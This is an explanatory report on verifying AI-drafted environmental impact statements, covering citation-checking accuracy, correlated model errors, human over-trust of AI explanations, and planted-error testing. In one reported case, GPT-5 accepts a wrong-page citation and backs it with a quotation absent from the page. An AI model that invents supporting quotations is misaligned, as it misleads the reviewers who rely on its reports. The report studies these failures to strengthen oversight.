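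### Checking that the passage supports the sentence

Models are much worse at noticing that a real source does not support a claim. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered citations from court opinions and legal briefs so that some pointed to a different case and others to the wrong page of the right case. Verma then gave 14 model configurations the sentence and the cited text and asked whether the text supported the sentence.

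The models caught at least 93% of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. An environmental review can easily contain the same kind of error, such as an acreage from the right survey but for the wrong route.

In one example, a sentence quoted a case as holding that statements "must be analyzed in context". The page Verma substituted was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported it with a quotation that was not on the page. It did something similar in about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed. A reviewer who reads only the model's explanation could easily believe it.

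An ordinary text search would have caught some of the errors that GPT-5 missed. When the altered citation included a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page in 92% of those misses. Software should therefore check quotations before a model reviews them.

Verma also told the models to check the exact page and not to claim that it "expressly states" something unless it does. With GPT-5.4 set to reason at length, these instructions raised the share of wrong-page errors caught in court opinions from 60% to 73%, but false alarms on good citations also rose, from 13% to 20%.

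A more expensive model may not be much better at checking citations. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested how well eight models judged whether sources supported claims. Their F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. Newer models have since overtaken all eight and may do better.

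Many false alarms have simple causes. *Peerify* (2026) examined 150 cases in which a model did not accept a supported claim. In 91% of them, the model was too strict (for example, because the passage did not repeat an exact count) or the search did not find the right passage. An agency can reduce these errors by giving its checking model the whole page and defining "supported" with examples.

### Numbers, omissions and steps

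Software can extract every acreage, date and cost from a draft and list the places where they differ. It cannot always determine whether a difference is an error, since 42 acres of wetland and 24 acres of protected wetland could both be right. If two chapters repeat the same wrong figure, the comparison misses it, so someone also has to trace each important number to its source.

The number of figures a checker traces strongly affects how many errors it finds. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI reviewer check short financial drafts with nine figures each, in which researchers had planted errors such as transposed digits or another company's revenue. The reviewer caught none of the errors when it could not look anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Current models also made few such errors when drafting. In another part of the experiment, all 120 drafts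 were fully correct. However, finding nine figures in standard company reports is much easier than writing an impact statement.

Omissions are harder for software to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system found 71. Together they found 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. A similar omission in an agency's draft could be the failure to answer the drought comment, and the agency might lose the case under *State Farm* because of it.

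An expert can find such omissions by comparing the draft with her own list and with a list of significant comments that staff compiled from the docket. Software can search the draft for each item. It may find the word "drought", but the expert has to decide whether the passage answers the biologist's point.

The project manager should confirm that each required step was taken by finding a record of it. If the draft describes two site visits, for example, there should be two dated field reports. Asking the model whether the visits took place does not help, because it can only repeat or guess at what the documents contain.

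### How many errors get through?

Suppose the bypass statement has 300 citations and 4% are faulty, so 12 are bad. A check that catches 90% of faulty citations would miss 1.2 of them on average. The probability that at least one remains is:

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

A second check of equal quality, if it is independent of the first, would also catch 90% of whatever the first one missed. Each faulty citation would then have only a 1% chance of getting past both:

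1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

The checks also flag good citations. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the first check would flag about 14 of the 288 good citations along with about 11 bad ones, so more than half its flags would be wrong. Two independent checks with that rate would together flag about 28 good citations. Someone has to resolve every flag, and a reviewer who has dismissed ten false alarms may dismiss the next flag too quickly.

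A catch rate of 90% is optimistic for checking whether sources support the claims they are cited for. If all 12 bad citations pointed to the wrong page of the right document, a check that performed as well as GPT-5.4 did on court opinions would miss about five of them and wrongly flag about 38 good citations.

### Why two similar models are not independent checks

The second check reduces the risk to 11% only if its misses are unrelated to those of the first. If both checks miss exactly the same citations, the risk stays at 72%. Language models tend to miss the same things, probably because developers train them on much of the same text in similar ways.

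Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap with nine models from seven developers. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to judging whether a source supports a claim. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and used a standard formula to estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth:

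effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

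If two citation checks had the same correlation, the chance that both miss a particular faulty citation would be:

0.1² + 0.39 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 4.5%

The probability that at least one bad citation remains would then be about 43% instead of 11%. The real correlation for citation checks could be higher or lower, but an agency should not assume it is zero.

Better models may not solve this problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors. People's forecasting errors are less correlated than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three leading models' forecasting errors, compared with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

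Using several models can still help if the agency doesn't rely on a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but that on 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. In Litvak's test, all the systems together caught 93 errors, while the best system alone caught 71. An agency should therefore have a person check anything that any model flags, and accept more false alarms.

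An agency can make its checks more independent by changing the method as well as the model. A text search, a lookup in the record and a biologist's reading of page 14 are likely to fail for different reasons.

### How well do people catch errors?

People often miss errors in fluent AI drafts, even in their own field. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy.

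A wrong suggestion can also lead an expert to make a mistake she would otherwise have avoided. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. A reviewer who finds no errors in the first five chapters of an impact statement may likewise read the sixth less carefully.

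Larger errors are easier to notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts detected 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They also often recognised a problem without changing their own rating. An agency can guard against this by requiring reviewers to resolve every doubt in writing.

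None of these experiments involved a regulatory analysis, and agency staff may have more time than a doctor answering messages. But a long impact statement gives reviewers many more chances to miss something.

The information shown beside a claim makes a large difference to how people judge it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third had an AI-written explanation of the answer.

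| Group had | Average time per answer | Judged correctly | Accepted as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three source paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the groups differed greatly in the kind of mistake they made. The AI explanation saved time mainly by making people more likely to agree. The averages imply that people with the explanation accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, compared with about 26% for those with the full article and 19% for those with the source paragraphs.

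Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. The participants were members of the public reading short articles. When an answer was a list or a summary, participants with the full article did better than those with the AI explanation. They also did somewhat better than those with the source paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. Source passages therefore work well for checking a single fact, but a reviewer should open the whole document to check a conclusion.

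An agency could base this check on a system described in *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026). For each generated entry, the system finds the three closest paragraphs in the source and puts the matching words in bold. It finds them with an ordinary search, which avoids the risk that a model asked for supporting text may invent some.

### What should "human in the loop" require?

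The Interior Department's order calls for a "human-in-the-loop", and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory expects experts to verify citations. Neither phrase specifies how many sources a reviewer should open, how long to spend or what error rate is acceptable. DOGE's plans allotted 12 minutes for a person to review a proposal, enough to check about 22 claims at 33 seconds each.

A useful policy would require reviewers to check every claim that supports a legal finding against its source, along with a random sample of the other claims. Reviewers would see source passages instead of the model's explanations, and their time for the review would depend on the number of claims rather than the deadline. The policy would also state how many errors in the sample require reviewers to send the whole draft back.

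Checking a sample of citations can help a reviewer judge a draft, but it isn't enough to repair one. Suppose 12 of a draft's 300 citations are bad. A reviewer who checks 60 at random has a better than 90% chance of picking at least one bad citation, but she will pick only two or three on average. If she corrects those and signs, about ten will remain.

The policy should also name the person responsible for each check, because a single signature on the cover gives everyone else a reason to assume that someone checked the details. The biologist could certify that she opened the wetland sources and looked for contrary studies. A lawyer could certify that the draft answers every significant comment, and the project manager could certify that the steps took place. The deciding official would sign for the reasons given for the decision.

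What an agency calls its AI tools may affect this sense of responsibility. MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, summarises an experiment in which managers reviewed documents that supposedly came from either an AI tool or an AI team member named Alex-3. Most managers behaved much the same either way, but those whose organisations already had "AI employees" monitored the work 16% less when it was attributed to Alex-3, and shifted responsibility from themselves to the AI. An agency would do better to call its drafting assistant a tool.

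### Tests with planted errors

Records with deliberate gaps are useful for testing a drafting assistant as well as for training it. Before an agency uses an assistant, it should also add contradictions to the test records, such as two surveys that give different acreages for the same wetland, and check whether the draft reports them.

The agency should test its checking process separately, by planting errors in a finished draft and giving it to the same software and reviewers that will check real analyses. The errors should vary in size and include wrong pages, figures from the wrong year and unanswered comments, because testing only with invented sources would overstate how well the process works. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which planted errors in astrophysics and machine learning papers, found that three of the stronger systems caught 57–73% of the subtle ones, while two reviewing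 models built for machine learning papers caught almost nothing.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If the process catches 45 of 50 planted errors, its true catch rate could be from about 79% to 96%, and the chance of leaving at least one bad citation in the bypass statement would be between about 41% and 94%.

Agencies could also plant a few errors in drafts under review to measure whether reviewers are still paying attention months later. Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert, though the evidence is thin. The reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* checked more when told that more drafts contained errors, but it was an AI model. Staff would need to list the planted errors and remove every one before anyone signs.

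### Does checking cancel out the time saved?

Checking an AI-drafted analysis can take more time than the AI saved. The experts in the impact-statement test estimated that an agent might save 1 to 5 hours per subsection. Checking 12 citations in a subsection at ten minutes each would take two hours, which is more than the low end of that estimate. The experts may have already allowed for some of this work, and a careful agency would check a person's draft too. But a person who has just written a section from its sources already knows much of what a reviewer of an AI draft has to look up.

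Some evidence from real use comes from medicine. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a study of 10,679 replies to patients in which access to AI drafts increased doctors' reading time and the length of their replies but did not change the time they spent replying. Sarah Preum, a researcher quoted in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), warns against leaving doctors "playing AI janitor". Her team found that adapting the model to each doctor's writing style improved accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26%.

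An agency can limit the work of checking by examining the riskier parts of the analysis more closely. Software can look up every document number and quotation with little effort, and experts can concentrate on the claims that support a required finding. The agency can check just a sample of the background paragraphs.

If an expert has to read every source and resolve the conflicts between them anyway, she may be better off writing the section herself and using the model to look for what she missed.
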